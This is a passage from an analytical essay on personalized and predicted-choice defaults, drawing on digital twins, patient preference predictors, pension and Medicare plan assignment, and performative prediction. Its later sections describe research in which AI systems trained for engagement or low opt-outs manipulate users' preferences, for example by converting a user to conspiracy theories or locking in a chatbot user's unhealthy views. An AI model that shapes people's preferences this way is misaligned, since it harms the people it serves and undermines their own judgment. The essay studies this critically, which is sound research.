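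This weakens the case for predicted-choice defaults, whose advantage over a single default is that they suit people who differ from the majority. Twins of this kind make those people look like everyone else. An architect who relied on these twins would collect far more data than one who knew only people's age, income, religion and similar traits, but would set much the same defaults.

Kinzinger and Hartmann had better results. They built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. The best raw accuracy, again measured as closeness, was 78.8 percent, and the best correlation was 0.59. Twins were more accurate when given a person's answers as a plain record of questions and replies than when given a summary of the person. More information also helped, though the last quarter of it added little.

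The difference in questions probably explains some of the gap. Kinzinger and Hartmann used questions held back from the same survey that supplied the twins' information, while Peng and colleagues wrote new ones, often about things the participants had never discussed. Stronger models may also extract more from the same records, but they cannot recover the information needed to answer a question if the records do not contain it. An offer of memory enhancement is much closer to Peng and colleagues' new questions than to a held-back question about work or family.

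### Asking for answers to sample dilemmas

A system can collect better evidence by asking people to make choices like the one it wants to predict. For example, each question in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* offered two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost. A system can use a series of such answers to estimate how much weight someone gives each feature. It can then apply those weights to a new pair of treatments to calculate the probability that the person would choose each one.

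The researchers generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, and each synthetic patient answered 48 such questions. In two of the four experiments, GPT-4 had to predict the answers to 20 questions that the researchers had withheld. Synthetic patients' answers are probably easier to predict than those of real patients, who get tired or change their minds halfway through.

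In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's answers to moral dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney, and asked them to predict the person's other answers. The models predicted little or no better with the examples than without them. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 answers, separately for each person, predicted the person's other decisions with a raw accuracy of 82.4 percent, or 76.1 percent when people could also be undecided. The 20 answers therefore contained enough information to tell people apart, but the language models failed to use it.

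A team at the National University of Singapore that includes some of the original proposers has combined sample dilemmas with a language model. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the system presents scenarios, learns how the person's priorities shift between them, and suggests a treatment for a new case. It also shows the values behind each suggestion and where they conflict. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7 percent of the time. That is the highest raw figure for a medical predictor mentioned here, but the project page doesn't say how many people took part or how the comparison was made. If participants saw the suggestion before they answered, some may have gone along with it.

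Sample dilemmas fail when the real choice depends on something they left out. A person's answers about survival and cost might predict their choice between two drugs very well, but not their refusal of an operation because a parent died in one. A system based only on Mara's answers about the benefits and risks of a better memory would miss her dread of surgery.

### Whether personalized predictors are needed

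Marchegiani argues that a language model fine-tuned on a patient's records is useless whether or not the records clearly state what the patient wanted. If they do, doctors and relatives should read the statement itself, with its date and context. If they contain nothing relevant, the model can only base its prediction on what other people tend to want, which makes it an ordinary population predictor that looks personal.

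As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever. It would search the patient's records for passages relevant to the decision and quote them, sorted into those for and against treatment, with a link to each source. Alice's family would see the doubts she confided to her friend next to her older statements of faith, and could decide which to believe.

Earp and colleagues had already answered a similar worry, that a personalized model might fall back on common opinions. They regard this as a technical problem that designers can address by choosing how much of the model to retrain and how many times to train it on the patient's material, then testing whether the result is accurate enough. They add that a predictor need only be compared with current hospital practice. Even one no more accurate than a relative would be faster, might draw on the last few weeks of a patient's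 life, and would be available to patients who have no relatives. These are good reasons to test such predictors in hospitals, but they do not show that fine-tuning will work, and the results with digital twins suggest that the worry is justified.

However, Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out the possibility that records contain a great deal of evidence about a person's preferences but no statement that a reader could quote. In the kidney study, none of a person's 20 answers settled the next case, so a retriever would have had nothing decisive to show, and someone reading all 20 might have learned little. Together, though, the answers let a simple model predict most of the person's other decisions. Because the model used that person's own answers, its prediction was more than a guess from the population.

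A retriever also cannot set a default by itself. It produces a list of passages that support different choices, and someone has to weigh them. Alice's family and doctors have to do this for her, but the provider could give Mara her own passages to weigh.

### What the system has to know

The more ambitious methods need the most personal data. A seat preference reveals little, but the records a language model might learn from could reveal an affair, a religious doubt or an illness that the person has told nobody about. They also contain other people's words. Mara's message history would include messages from her late sister, who cannot agree to their use.

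Sunstein distinguishes between a choice architect knowing someone's past choices and sharing them with others. Personalized defaults seem to require the architect to know them. People may well accept this but still object to the sharing. If they do, Sunstein thinks the law should probably forbid it, although a ban would make personalized defaults harder to produce.

He also proposes to apply the method to privacy itself. If an architect knows that Jones is fiercely protective of her privacy, it can set her defaults to keep her information private. When in doubt, it should ask. But someone must first observe Jones to learn that she values her privacy. Private defaults can limit what happens to her data afterward, but they don't justify collecting the data needed for the prediction. Asking her at the beginning avoids this problem, though it requires her to make one active choice.

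Earp and colleagues would likewise have patients give permission in advance and say which sources the system may use. They also note that a hospital can run an openly available language model on its own computers, so no records leave the building. Marchegiani's retriever would need stricter protection because it shows relatives the patient's exact words. Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could read the passages first.

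### Choices that nobody has made before

All these methods depend on people having made the choice in question, or one very like it. When an enhancement is new, no one has accepted or refused it, so a system has no earlier choice by the same person to repeat and no choices by similar people to use. It could extrapolate from choices about laser eye surgery, language courses or coffee, but it could not measure how closely those choices correlate with accepting a permanent change to memory. A language model could draw on years of arguments and novels about enhancement, but what people write about it may differ from what they do when a clinic offers them an appointment.

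Researchers could still describe the enhancement to people and ask whether they would accept it, much as Earp and colleagues would test medical predictors on imagined illnesses. For a new enhancement, answers to hypothetical offers are the only way to check the system's predictions. Researchers could ask thousands of people, hold back some of the answers, and measure how well the system predicted them. They could ask again after two weeks to see how many people gave the same answer. If the system did very well on this test, its 0.95 for Mara would be a well-supported estimate of the probability that she would say yes to a description of the enhancement.

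Whether she would agree to the operation is a separate question. Sunstein notes that many people say in surveys that they would choose green energy, but few sign up for it where they have to do so themselves. He calls the difference something of a mystery. Green energy may be hard to find and select, or the survey answers may be somewhat artificial. Researchers could measure the gap for electricity by comparing what people said with what they did, but they cannot do this for a new enhancement until people have responded to real offers.

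The first replies would help, but they would come from people who had made up their minds. Mara's two colleagues accepted, and others may have refused at once. A default would apply only to people who, like Mara, have not answered. A system that learned from the replies would have to assume that people who stayed silent want the same things as those who replied.

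## The rule that turns a prediction into a default, and trials of it

Even if the provider accepts that Mara would say yes with probability 0.95, it still has to decide what happens if she stays silent. That decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Sunstein favors the arrangement with the lowest sum of decision and error costs, which becomes a usable rule once someone puts numbers on those costs.

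### Comparing two mistakes

Call the options A and B, and let p be the probability that the person would choose A. Let L_A be the loss from wrongly defaulting them to A when they would have chosen B, and L_B the loss from wrongly defaulting them to B. Suppose for now that nobody opts out. A default of A is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost, meaning its average cost over many such cases, is (1 − p) × L_A. A default of B is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × L_B. A is the cheaper default when (1 − p) × L_A is less than p × L_B, which rearranges to:

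p > L_A / (L_A + L_B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the architect should use the predicted-choice default, which gives people whichever option they are more likely to choose. If wrongly defaulting someone to A is nine times as bad as the opposite mistake, the threshold rises to 0.9. An architect who minimizes expected harm will therefore sometimes default people to the option they probably would not choose.

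Mara is such a person. Let A be the enhancement, and suppose that L_A is 100 and L_B is 4. These figures are illustrative, but the enhancement's permanence is a good reason to make L_A much larger, since someone who wrongly keeps her old memory can still have the operation next year. The threshold is 100/104, or about 0.96. At 0.95, Mara is just below it, so the better default is no enhancement, even though the system predicts that she would accept.

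The provider can also ask her. Suppose that asking costs 1, mostly in time and trouble, and that she answers.

| Probability that Mara would accept | Expected cost of enhancing her by default | Expected cost of leaving her memory alone by default | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 4 | 1 |

At a probability of 0.95, asking has a lower expected loss than either default. With these losses, the same is true for any probability between 0.25 and 0.99. Below 0.25, Mara is so unlikely to accept that the question isn't worth her time. Above 0.99, the risk of an unwanted operation is so small that its expected loss is lower than the loss from asking.

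A more dangerous operation raises the upper limit, but a good enough system could still pass it. If L_A were 10,000, for example, the limit would be 0.9999. As p approaches 1, the expected loss from enhancing Mara by default approaches zero, while the loss from asking her stays at 1. With near-perfect accuracy, expected loss alone therefore gives no reason to ask. Someone who thinks the provider should ask anyway needs a reason that does not depend on preventing mistakes. They could add the value of deciding for oneself to the calculation, but they would first have to explain why deciding has value when the outcome would be the same.

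But near-perfect accuracy is hard to establish. If the system reports 0.999 and the true figure is 0.98, enhancing Mara by default has an expected loss of 2, twice that of asking her. A system that is wrong once in a hundred cases has about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 predictions in a row right, so even 300 correct predictions in a row would barely show that a system had passed the 0.99 limit.

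The table also treats Mara's answer as correct by definition. That is right if the system is predicting what she would say today. If it is predicting how she will later judge the operation, her answer today is only a forecast too, and the system's forecast may be better. A default could then be better than asking her, even if asking took no time or effort.

An accurate forecast of her answer doesn't determine the two losses either. Someone has to decide how much worse an unwanted operation is than a missed one, and whose losses to count. A clinic that earns a fee for each operation loses money whenever a willing customer stays silent. If the clinic counts that money in L_B, the threshold falls and more unwilling people have operations.

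### When some people opt out

The formula so far assumes that nobody opts out. To allow for opting out, let q_A be the share of people wrongly defaulted to A who stay there, and k the loss from having to opt out. The average loss from wrongly defaulting someone to A is then q_A × L_A + (1 − q_A) × k. This average replaces L_A in the formula, and a similar sum replaces L_B.

Suppose objecting is a loss of 1 for Mara, the same as answering a question, and only 10 percent of unwilling people would fail to object. The average loss from a wrong enhancement default falls from 100 to 10.9. At p = 0.95, the expected loss from that default is about 0.55, so it is now better than asking. If 30 percent of unwilling people would fail to object, the expected loss is about 1.5 and asking is better again. The default and asking have equal expected losses when the share is about 19 percent.

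An easy way to opt out can therefore make up for a less accurate prediction. Sunstein's condition that people be able to opt out is important, but the rule also depends on whether unwilling people actually do so. The provider would need to know how many of them would object among people who, like Mara, have already left one offer unanswered. Such people are probably slower to reply than most. Mara's dread of operations, which is her reason for refusing, could also keep her from opening letters about one.

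### Procrastination and the case for asking

Treating q_A as fixed is a simplification, because people leave a default sooner when it suits them badly. Carroll, Choi and colleagues modeled this for the 401(k), the standard American workplace savings plan, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009).

In Carroll and colleagues' model, each employee has an ideal savings rate, and the employer sets a default rate. The effort of switching varies from period to period, since some weeks are busier than others. In each period, employees can make the effort and move to their ideal rate for good, or wait and suffer a loss proportional to the square of the distance between the default and the ideal. Waiting for a quiet week can be sensible. But employees may also have present bias, a tendency to give the future too little weight compared with today, which the model expresses as a number β. An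 employee whose β is 0.5 counts next month's loss at half its value, and may put off switching month after month. Carroll and colleagues count the losses without this bias when they judge which arrangement is best.

Employees with moderate present bias do worst when the default is a middling distance from their ideal. They lose little by keeping a default that is close to it, and they switch at once from one that is far away, losing only the time and effort of switching. In between, they lose a good deal over the years because the default is never bad enough to make them switch right away.

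The best arrangement depends on how much people procrastinate and how much their ideal rates differ:

- If they procrastinate little and want similar things, the employer should set the default in the middle of the range.
- If they procrastinate little but want very different things, a default toward one end of the range is better. It suits some employees and is bad enough for others to make them leave quickly.
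- If they procrastinate more, active choice becomes best once their ideal rates differ enough.
- If they procrastinate severely, active choice is best however little their ideal rates differ.

The default at one end of the range is surprising because Sunstein and Thaler had suggested that a good default is one that few people leave, whereas here the employer deliberately provokes some employees into leaving. The data give some support for this. Where new employees stayed out of the plan unless they signed up, those who eventually chose to save the most had on average signed up soonest.

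Carroll and colleagues point out that their model's results still hold if the employer can set a personalized default for each person but sees that person's ideal rate imprecisely. The relevant range is then the range of ideal rates among people for whom the employer has made the same prediction. Better predictions narrow this range, which strengthens the case for a default set at the predicted rate. Severe procrastinators are an exception as long as any error remains, because they would never correct even a small one and the model adds up their losses indefinitely without discounting them. If the prediction is exactly right, they have nothing to correct and the default beats asking even for them, so the model gives the same result as the simpler rule when prediction is perfect.

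Applied to Mara's case, the model suggests that the people most likely to have an operation they didn't want are the mildly unwilling. Someone appalled by the offer will probably object the day the letter arrives, but someone mildly unwilling may leave it until next week. A week's delay in changing a savings rate loses them very little, whereas an unwanted operation imposes its whole loss on one day. The provider therefore should not copy the employer in using an unwelcome default to get a reply.

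Carroll and colleagues also studied a large financial company that, until November 1997, required new employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join the savings plan. Only about 5 percent didn't return it, and the company left them out of the plan, though it hadn't announced that it would. The company then switched to a telephone system, under which employees who did nothing stayed out. By their third month, 69 percent of people hired in the first seven months of 1997 had joined, compared with 41 percent of those hired in the same months of 1998. The 1998 group took thirty months to reach 69 percent.

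The employees who had to reply also chose savings rates close, on average, to those their successors had reached after thirty months, and their choices were no more erratic. Requiring an early answer seems to have led people to make sooner a decision they would have made anyway. The company also replaced paper with telephones and changed the plan at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form. Carroll and colleagues think most of those changes made the plan more attractive. If so, the form's effect was larger than 28 percentage points.

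Reminding people is much less effective than requiring an answer. At another company, researchers mailed a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who had not joined the plan. Of the 123 who filled it in, 3.3 percent joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who did not reply. A second letter to Mara might have as little effect. At the financial company, the form came in a packet with legally required forms, and the personnel department followed up with people who forgot it. Mara's provider could similarly ask her at an appointment she has to attend anyway.

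The case for asking is weaker where the architect knows more than the person. Carroll and colleagues would have employees choose how much to save, since many seem to have a reasonable idea, but would give them a default set of investments. A provider could divide Mara's decision the same way, asking whether she wants the enhancement and setting a default for the surgical technique.

### A pension default set by age

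Employers have seldom tailored savings defaults to individuals, partly because they worry about the legal risk of treating employees unequally. Goda and Manchester (2010), in *Incorporating Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection*, found an employer that had set defaults by age. In 2002, this large non-profit organization let its staff choose between two pension plans. The old plan paid a pension based on salary and years of service. In the new plan, the employer paid into an account whose final value depended on investments. Employees who did nothing moved to the new plan if they were under 45 and stayed in the old one if they were 45 or older. The choice was irreversible, which makes it an unusually close parallel to Mara's.

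Goda and Manchester measured the default's effect by comparing employees just under 45 with those just over 45. The two groups were nearly alike, so any sudden jump in enrollment at that age would have to come from the default. Among the 353 employees within five years of the cutoff, being under 45 raised the probability of joining the new plan by about 60 percentage points. This appears to be the source of Sunstein's 60 percent figure. Just over half of the whole staff made no active choice, even though they could never change their decision later.

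That result shows that the default was powerful, but not that it suited the people who got it. To find out, Goda and Manchester simulated how much each plan would be worth to each of 925 employees. They allowed for the chance of leaving early and for good and bad investment returns, and converted each uncertain pension into the guaranteed sum that the employee would value equally. They then looked for the age cutoff that gave the highest total value if everyone accepted the default.

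Assuming a moderate dislike of risk, the best cutoff was 47, close to the one the employer had used. It put only six people in the plan that was worth less to them, and they lost 3.6 percent of the value on average. Using either plan as a single default would have put about half the staff in the plan that was worse for them, and they would have lost an average of 42 percent if the default was the old plan and 34 percent if it was the new one.

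The rule uses only age and makes only six errors among 925 people, but this result depends on assuming that all employees dislike risk equally and that the employer knows how much. When Goda and Manchester let dislike of risk vary randomly from person to person, about 110 employees (12 percent) got the worse plan, and their average loss was 14 percent. When they instead assumed that employees disliked risk very strongly, the best policy was to leave everyone in the old plan. Personnel files record age but not how someone feels about risk, so an employer would have to ask employees or infer it from their other choices.

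This default followed predicted benefit. Goda and Manchester calculated which plan would be worth more to an employee, not which one the employee would pick. A 40-year-old who wanted a guaranteed pension at almost any price would have counted as correctly placed in the new plan, though a predicted-choice default would have put them in the old one.

### Matching patients to drug plans

A much larger trial began when Medicare, the American health insurance program for older and disabled people, started to cover prescription drugs through private plans in January 2006. Millions of members had until then received their drugs through Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, and needed a new plan immediately. If they did not choose one, the federal agency that runs Medicare assigned them at random among the cheaper plans in their region. By law, it could consider nothing about them except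 where they lived. The agency had the wrong location for about 107,000 people, because it had an old address or that of whoever managed their money.

To improve on this, officials in Maine compared each person's prescriptions from the previous three months with the lists of drugs that ten plans covered, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A plan scored two points for each of the person's drugs that it covered without prior approval, one for each that it covered only with approval, and none for each that it did not cover. If someone took two drugs and a plan covered one without approval and the other only with it, the plan scored three points out of four, a match rate of 75 percent. If plans tied, the program favored those that included the person's usual pharmacy, and then chose at random.

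The random assignments had given only about a third of the 31,729 people a perfect match, and a fifth had match rates below 20 percent. Maine moved the 14,558 people whose match rates were below 80 percent, and their average rose from 34 percent to 99.9 percent. This increase is a limited test of the program, because the program chose plans by match rate and officials then used the same measure to judge its success. The increase does show that a suitable plan existed for nearly everyone and that random assignment had often missed it. GAO's figures do not show how many people got drugs they would otherwise have gone without.

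Hoadley, Summer and colleagues (2007), in *The Role of Beneficiary-Centered Assignment for Medicare Part D*, interviewed officials in six states that had matched people to plans in this way. Everyone could opt out, and few did. New York wrote to certain members of its drug assistance program, named the best plan for each, and said it would enroll them unless they objected. Fewer than 2 percent objected. Nevada had no authority to assign people without permission, so it mailed its members a form to return if they wanted help. About 10 percent returned it. The states and their programs differed in other ways, but the gap is so wide that the default must explain a good part of it.

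A default can fit people badly even if few of them object. Nationally, about 30 percent of the people the federal agency had assigned to plans at random had switched by November 2006. If the plans fitted people elsewhere as badly as they did in Maine, about two thirds of those assigned had a plan that restricted or left out at least one of their drugs. Even if everyone who switched came from that group, more than half of the group kept their plan. Some of them may have needed only a form from their doctor to get their drugs. Still, in Mara's case, the share of people who keep a default that doesn't suit them had to be below about 19 percent for the enhancement default to beat asking. People would surely object more readily to brain surgery than to a drug plan, but the provider would have to show this.

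Matching also took up more of people's time than one might expect of a default. Pennsylvania assigned about 150,000 people, gave them ten days to object, and received almost 80,000 telephone calls. Callers mostly wanted to know what was happening, whether they would lose their existing benefits, and whether they had to do anything. The number of calls fell to 27,500 the next year, when people were more used to the process. A choice architect who compares the burden of a default with the burden of asking people to choose should count these calls.

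Maine chose each person's default plan by predicted benefit, judged narrowly by whether the plan covered the drugs the person already took. The federal agency objected that this assumed people should stay on the same drugs, when many could switch to a similar one covered by the plan originally assigned to them by lottery. The objection has some force, because a prescription record shows what a doctor once ordered, not which of the alternatives the patient would choose. But switching would mean that sick people changed their medicine to suit a randomly assigned plan. Records also go out of date, and Maine reassigned another 10,200 people for 2007.

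New Jersey came closer to predicting choices. Its officials designed their program to simulate the decision a person would have reached with the help of a counselor or the government's search tool. This is what an informed version of the person would choose, much like the informed shopper in Sunstein's choice engine. In October 2005, the state sent about 210,000 people letters that named the plan or plans that fitted them best, with a full list of eligible plans on the back. About 130,000 wrote back within a month or two to request the suggested plan. If people did not answer, the state enrolled them in the plan that fitted best, or chose at random among those that fitted equally well. Of those who received letters, 79 percent ended up in a plan the program had identified as the best fit.

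New Jersey thus asked people first and used the default only for those who did not reply, so it had to rely on a prediction alone for far fewer people. Officials could also check the prediction against the replies, though these are weaker evidence than they would be if people had chosen before seeing the recommendation.

An architect can use the same records to pursue a different goal. Medicare pays most of the charges for members on low incomes, so it has its own interest in which plan they join. KFF Health News' *Medicare Could Save Billions By Scrapping Random Drug Plan Assignment* describes a simulation by Zhang and colleagues in which an algorithm used past drug claims to match people to plans. The government would have saved an average of $743 per person. Patients would have gained too, since the share of prescriptions that a plan subjected to review fell from 29 to 19 percent. In this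 case, what benefited the government mostly benefited patients as well. But when the cheapest plan for the government isn't the best one for the patient, the architect can use the same data to set either as the default, and the patient may not be able to tell from the letter whose interest the architect put first.

### Recommended settings for phones

The clearest example of predicted choice comes from phone apps, which ask for permission to use things like a person's location, contacts and photographs. Someone with 50 apps may have to make a hundred or more of these decisions, and because people differ in how much privacy they want, no single default suits everyone. Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016), in *Follow My Recommendations*, built an assistant for Android phones that makes most of these decisions for its user.

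The assistant asks the user some questions. *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, a poster by the same team, explains that it then assigns the user to a profile of like-minded people. The assistant recommends that profile's settings. This combines a little active choice with extrapolation from similar people, and it predicts the user's own preference rather than which setting would be safest for them. The user reviews the recommendations before adopting them, so they are not quite defaults.

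An early draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, describes two field studies. In one, the team built the system from the preferences of 84 people, and in the other, 51 people tried it. *Assistance, Please! Smartphone Users Prefer Help with Privacy Settings* (Schaffhauser, 2016) reports that users in the published study adopted 79 percent of the recommendations. The assistant then sent them daily prompts to keep reviewing their settings.

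The cost rule suggests why prediction suits phone permissions. Suppose that the 79 percent measures accuracy, and that a phone applied all the recommended settings without review. About 21 settings in a hundred would be wrong, but asking about every setting would take a hundred decisions. Ignoring the few opening questions, prediction is better unless a wrong setting is nearly five times as bad as having to make one decision. Wrongly letting a game see someone's photographs may well be that bad. Most wrong permissions probably aren't, and the user can change them later. So a system with 79 percent accuracy could reasonably set someone's phone, even though one with 95 percent accuracy should still ask Mara.

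But the 79 percent measures how often people accepted the assistant's suggestions, and some may have accepted because they trusted it or were tired of the subject. Researchers could test this by giving some users recommendations meant for someone else's profile. The closer those users' acceptance rate came to 79 percent, the more of the agreement would have come from the recommendation itself rather than from the assistant predicting what people wanted.

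## How the default and the forecast change the choice they predict

### Why acceptance does not confirm a prediction

The number of people who keep a default is a poor measure of how well the provider predicted their choices. Suppose a system predicts that each of 100 people would choose A, and the provider makes A their default. If the provider had asked them, 70 would have chosen A and 30 would have chosen B. Of those 30, 10 opt out and 20 keep A because it is the default. The provider sees 90 people with A and concludes that the system is right 90 percent of the time, when the true figure is 70 percent.

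More generally, let a be the system's true accuracy and s the share of people with the wrong default who keep it. If everyone who wants the default also keeps it, the acceptance rate is a + s × (1 − a). Here s is two thirds, so a system that was right half the time would have an acceptance rate of 83 percent, and one that was always wrong would still have 67 percent. The provider could calculate accuracy from the acceptance rate if it knew s. But to measure s, it would have to know what the people who kept the default would have chosen without it.

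People's acceptance of a default can greatly overstate how often they would have chosen the same option unprompted, even when accepting is good for them. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared people with AI models in a game where players chose between baskets of prizes and spent points to look inside them. Half the games offered one basket as a default. The other half offered none, but the researchers knew which basket would have been the default. People chose that basket 51 percent of the time without the default and 88 percent of the time with it. The default was still useful to them because it was the basket with the most prizes, and they earned about 175 points in games with a default, compared with 161 in games without one.

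Asking people afterward whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem, because the default may have changed what they want. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold 2022) discusses cafeterias that switch to smaller plates to reduce waste. Customers are reportedly just as satisfied, but they would report this whether the smaller plates had corrected a mistake of taking too much or given them a new preference. The size of a plate suggests how much it is normal to eat, so a smaller plate may change how much people want.

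A better remedy is to ask a random sample of people to choose without a default. Their answers are a fair guide to what the others would have said. If the provider asks 400 people and 70 percent choose A, the true share is probably within about 4.5 percentage points of that. The people in the sample spend time that a default would have saved them, and the provider has to repeat the sampling as people and products change. It also has to get an answer from nearly everyone in the sample, because people who ignore questions are the ones a default affects most.

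Mara's provider would therefore have to draw its sample from people who left the first offer unanswered. The results could show that 95 percent of people with a prediction of 0.95 say yes, but not whether Mara is among the other 5 percent. Asking a few hundred people so that thousands can skip the question makes sense for airline seats, but a brain surgery provider that can get an answer from everyone in its sample has to explain why it doesn't ask the rest.

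### Systems that learn their own influence

The problem gets worse when a system learns from its own results. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default on a loan charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

In ordinary machine learning, designers look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the data people produce once someone uses that model to make decisions, and the model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ). Designers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting each new model to the data people produced under the last one. A model is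 performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

A default can become stable in this sense even if most people would choose something else. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people of some type would choose A if asked, the other 60 would choose B, and two thirds of the people who get the wrong default keep it. If the provider starts with A as the default, the 40 who want A keep it, and so do 40 of the other 60. A system trained on these records predicts that such people choose A 80 percent of the time, so the provider leaves the default at A. If the provider had started with B, about 87 of the 100 would have ended up with B, and the system would have predicted B.

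Whenever more than half of the people with the wrong default keep it, people's choices will seem to confirm either default, whatever they want. The random assignment of Medicare drug plans may have met this condition. The provider would also find nothing wrong if it tested the system on its own records, because 80 percent of the people given a 0.8 probability of taking A would take it.

A cautious default also feeds back into the forecast. Even when the system gives Mara a 0.95 chance of accepting the memory enhancement, her default is to keep the memory she has. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people like her would accept if asked, but only 40 sign up on their own. After retraining, the system would give people like Mara a 0.4 chance of accepting, and the provider would take this as proof that it had been right not to enhance them by default.

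Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining eventually settles on a stable model if a small change in the model produces only a small change in people's behavior, among other conditions. Predicted-choice defaults break this condition, because a shift in the prediction from 0.49 to 0.51 can switch someone's default and with it their choice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes several ways to make retraining more stable, such as slowing it down or protecting underrepresented groups. These might stop defaults from switching back and forth, but the provider still would not know whether people wanted A or B. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also gives cases in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

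Aiming directly for the lowest performative risk has a different drawback, which is that it can favor an exaggerated forecast over a correct one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the same mathematics applies to people. Suppose that members of one group would choose A 70 percent of the time if the forecast for them were 50 percent, and that each point added to the forecast raises this rate by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75 percent is then exactly right, because the extra 25 points raise the rate from 70 to 75 percent. But a forecast of 83 percent has a smaller average squared error, even though only about 77 percent of the group then choose A. The higher forecast makes people behave more alike and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A provider that rewards a system only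 for accuracy may therefore be rewarding it for pushing people toward one option.

### Systems that change what people want

In the cases above, the default changed what people did. An AI system may also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by the computer scientists Carroll (not the pension economist), Foote and colleagues, studies this by extending the standard mathematical model of decision-making, which scores every action with one fixed reward function. In the extended model, the scores depend on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

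In one example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, and at first scores each showing at −100. But a single showing makes him a believer, and from then on he scores each one at +100. Three showings give a total of +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each turn will convert him whenever it has more than two turns, although he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have much the same incentive.

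A system that sets defaults would have this incentive too if its designers trained it to keep opt-outs low over many years. It could succeed by predicting people's choices better, or by gradually making people content with whatever it predicts. The designers could weaken the incentive by scoring the system only against the answers of people who had no default. Some incentive would remain, because years of earlier defaults may have shaped those answers too.

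It is hard to say what such a system should aim for instead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgment counts, such as that of the person at the start or that of the person at each moment along the way. Each objective either rewards some influence that people would find objectionable or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. The researchers are still fairly hopeful, because people manage, without having solved this problem, to help friends whose wishes change.

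Later work offers some evidence that delegation changes the pattern of people's choices. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) combined a large field study with an online experiment in which people or AI agents chose things like films and books. The agents' choices were more conventional than people's own and covered a narrower range for each individual. The experiment measured choices, not tastes, but someone who only receives conventional films has little chance to find out that they like less conventional ones, and a system trained on their viewing record would have no evidence of that preference.

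### Whether defaults hold people to their past

A system can also err by preventing people from changing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate what they call reward lock-in with a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences that a man called Charlie has when he first uses it. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A default based on past choices could do something similar on a smaller scale. If a man used to care only about price, it could keep giving him the cheapest insurance long after he has started a family.

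Sunstein imagines that an architect can keep updating its predictions. This works well when people generate new evidence. For example, a system can use the birth of a child to predict that the father will now want better insurance. But much of the evidence comes from the defaults themselves. Suppose a woman always chose aisle seats while her son was small, and a travel site now assigns them to her. Her son has grown up and she would prefer a window, but not enough to change the booking. Each flight adds another aisle seat to her record, so even hourly updates could raise the predicted probability that she wants the aisle.

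A provider can reduce this problem by recording whether a person picked an option or merely kept the default, and by giving more weight to the options they picked. It can also give less weight to older evidence and occasionally ask people what they want. If the woman has not picked a seat herself for five years, the site's forecast of her choice should become less certain, however often she has flown.

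Fabian and Dold think people find out what suits them by trying things, noticing how they feel, and adjusting. Someone who hopes to become an astronaut may keep skipping the gym but love a course in astrochemistry, and discover that they would rather do research on the ground. Fabian and Dold call preferences formed this way agentic, and think choice architects can identify them and use them to justify nudges. If so, a system could learn from the record of someone's experiments. But a default that had spared this person the gym and the course would also have prevented the discovery, and the system would have had no record of those experiments.

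### Telling people the forecast

Mara's provider has to tell her about her default, and she may well ask what the system predicted. Hearing either could change her answer.

The extreme case is a contrarian who has two options, A and B, and always chooses the opposite of what the system announces. No definite announcement can be correct, even if the system can predict exactly how the contrarian would respond to each one. The system could still predict correctly in secret, for example by announcing A and sealing a prediction of B in an envelope.

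Announcing a probability can make a correct forecast possible. Suppose the contrarian chooses A with probability 1 − p whenever the system announces that the probability is p. If the system announces 0.9, the true probability becomes 0.1. The announcement is correct only if p = 1 − p, so the system has to announce 0.5, which gives it no basis for choosing a default.

More generally, let g(p) be the probability that someone chooses A after hearing the forecast p. A public forecast is correct if g(p) = p. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes two 1954 papers that answered this worry, one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on social events in general.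 Both papers used theorems from topology to prove that a correct public forecast exists even though people react to it, as long as their reactions change continuously with the forecast.

The proof for a single probability compares the curve g(p) with the diagonal line on which g(p) equals p. Because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, the curve is on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and on or below it at p = 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct.

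For example, suppose an election candidate would get 55 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters sympathize with underdogs, so the candidate loses half a point for every point the published forecast is above 50. If a pollster publishes 55 percent, the candidate gets 52.5 and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 53.3 percent, the candidate loses about 1.7 points and gets 53.3, as forecast.

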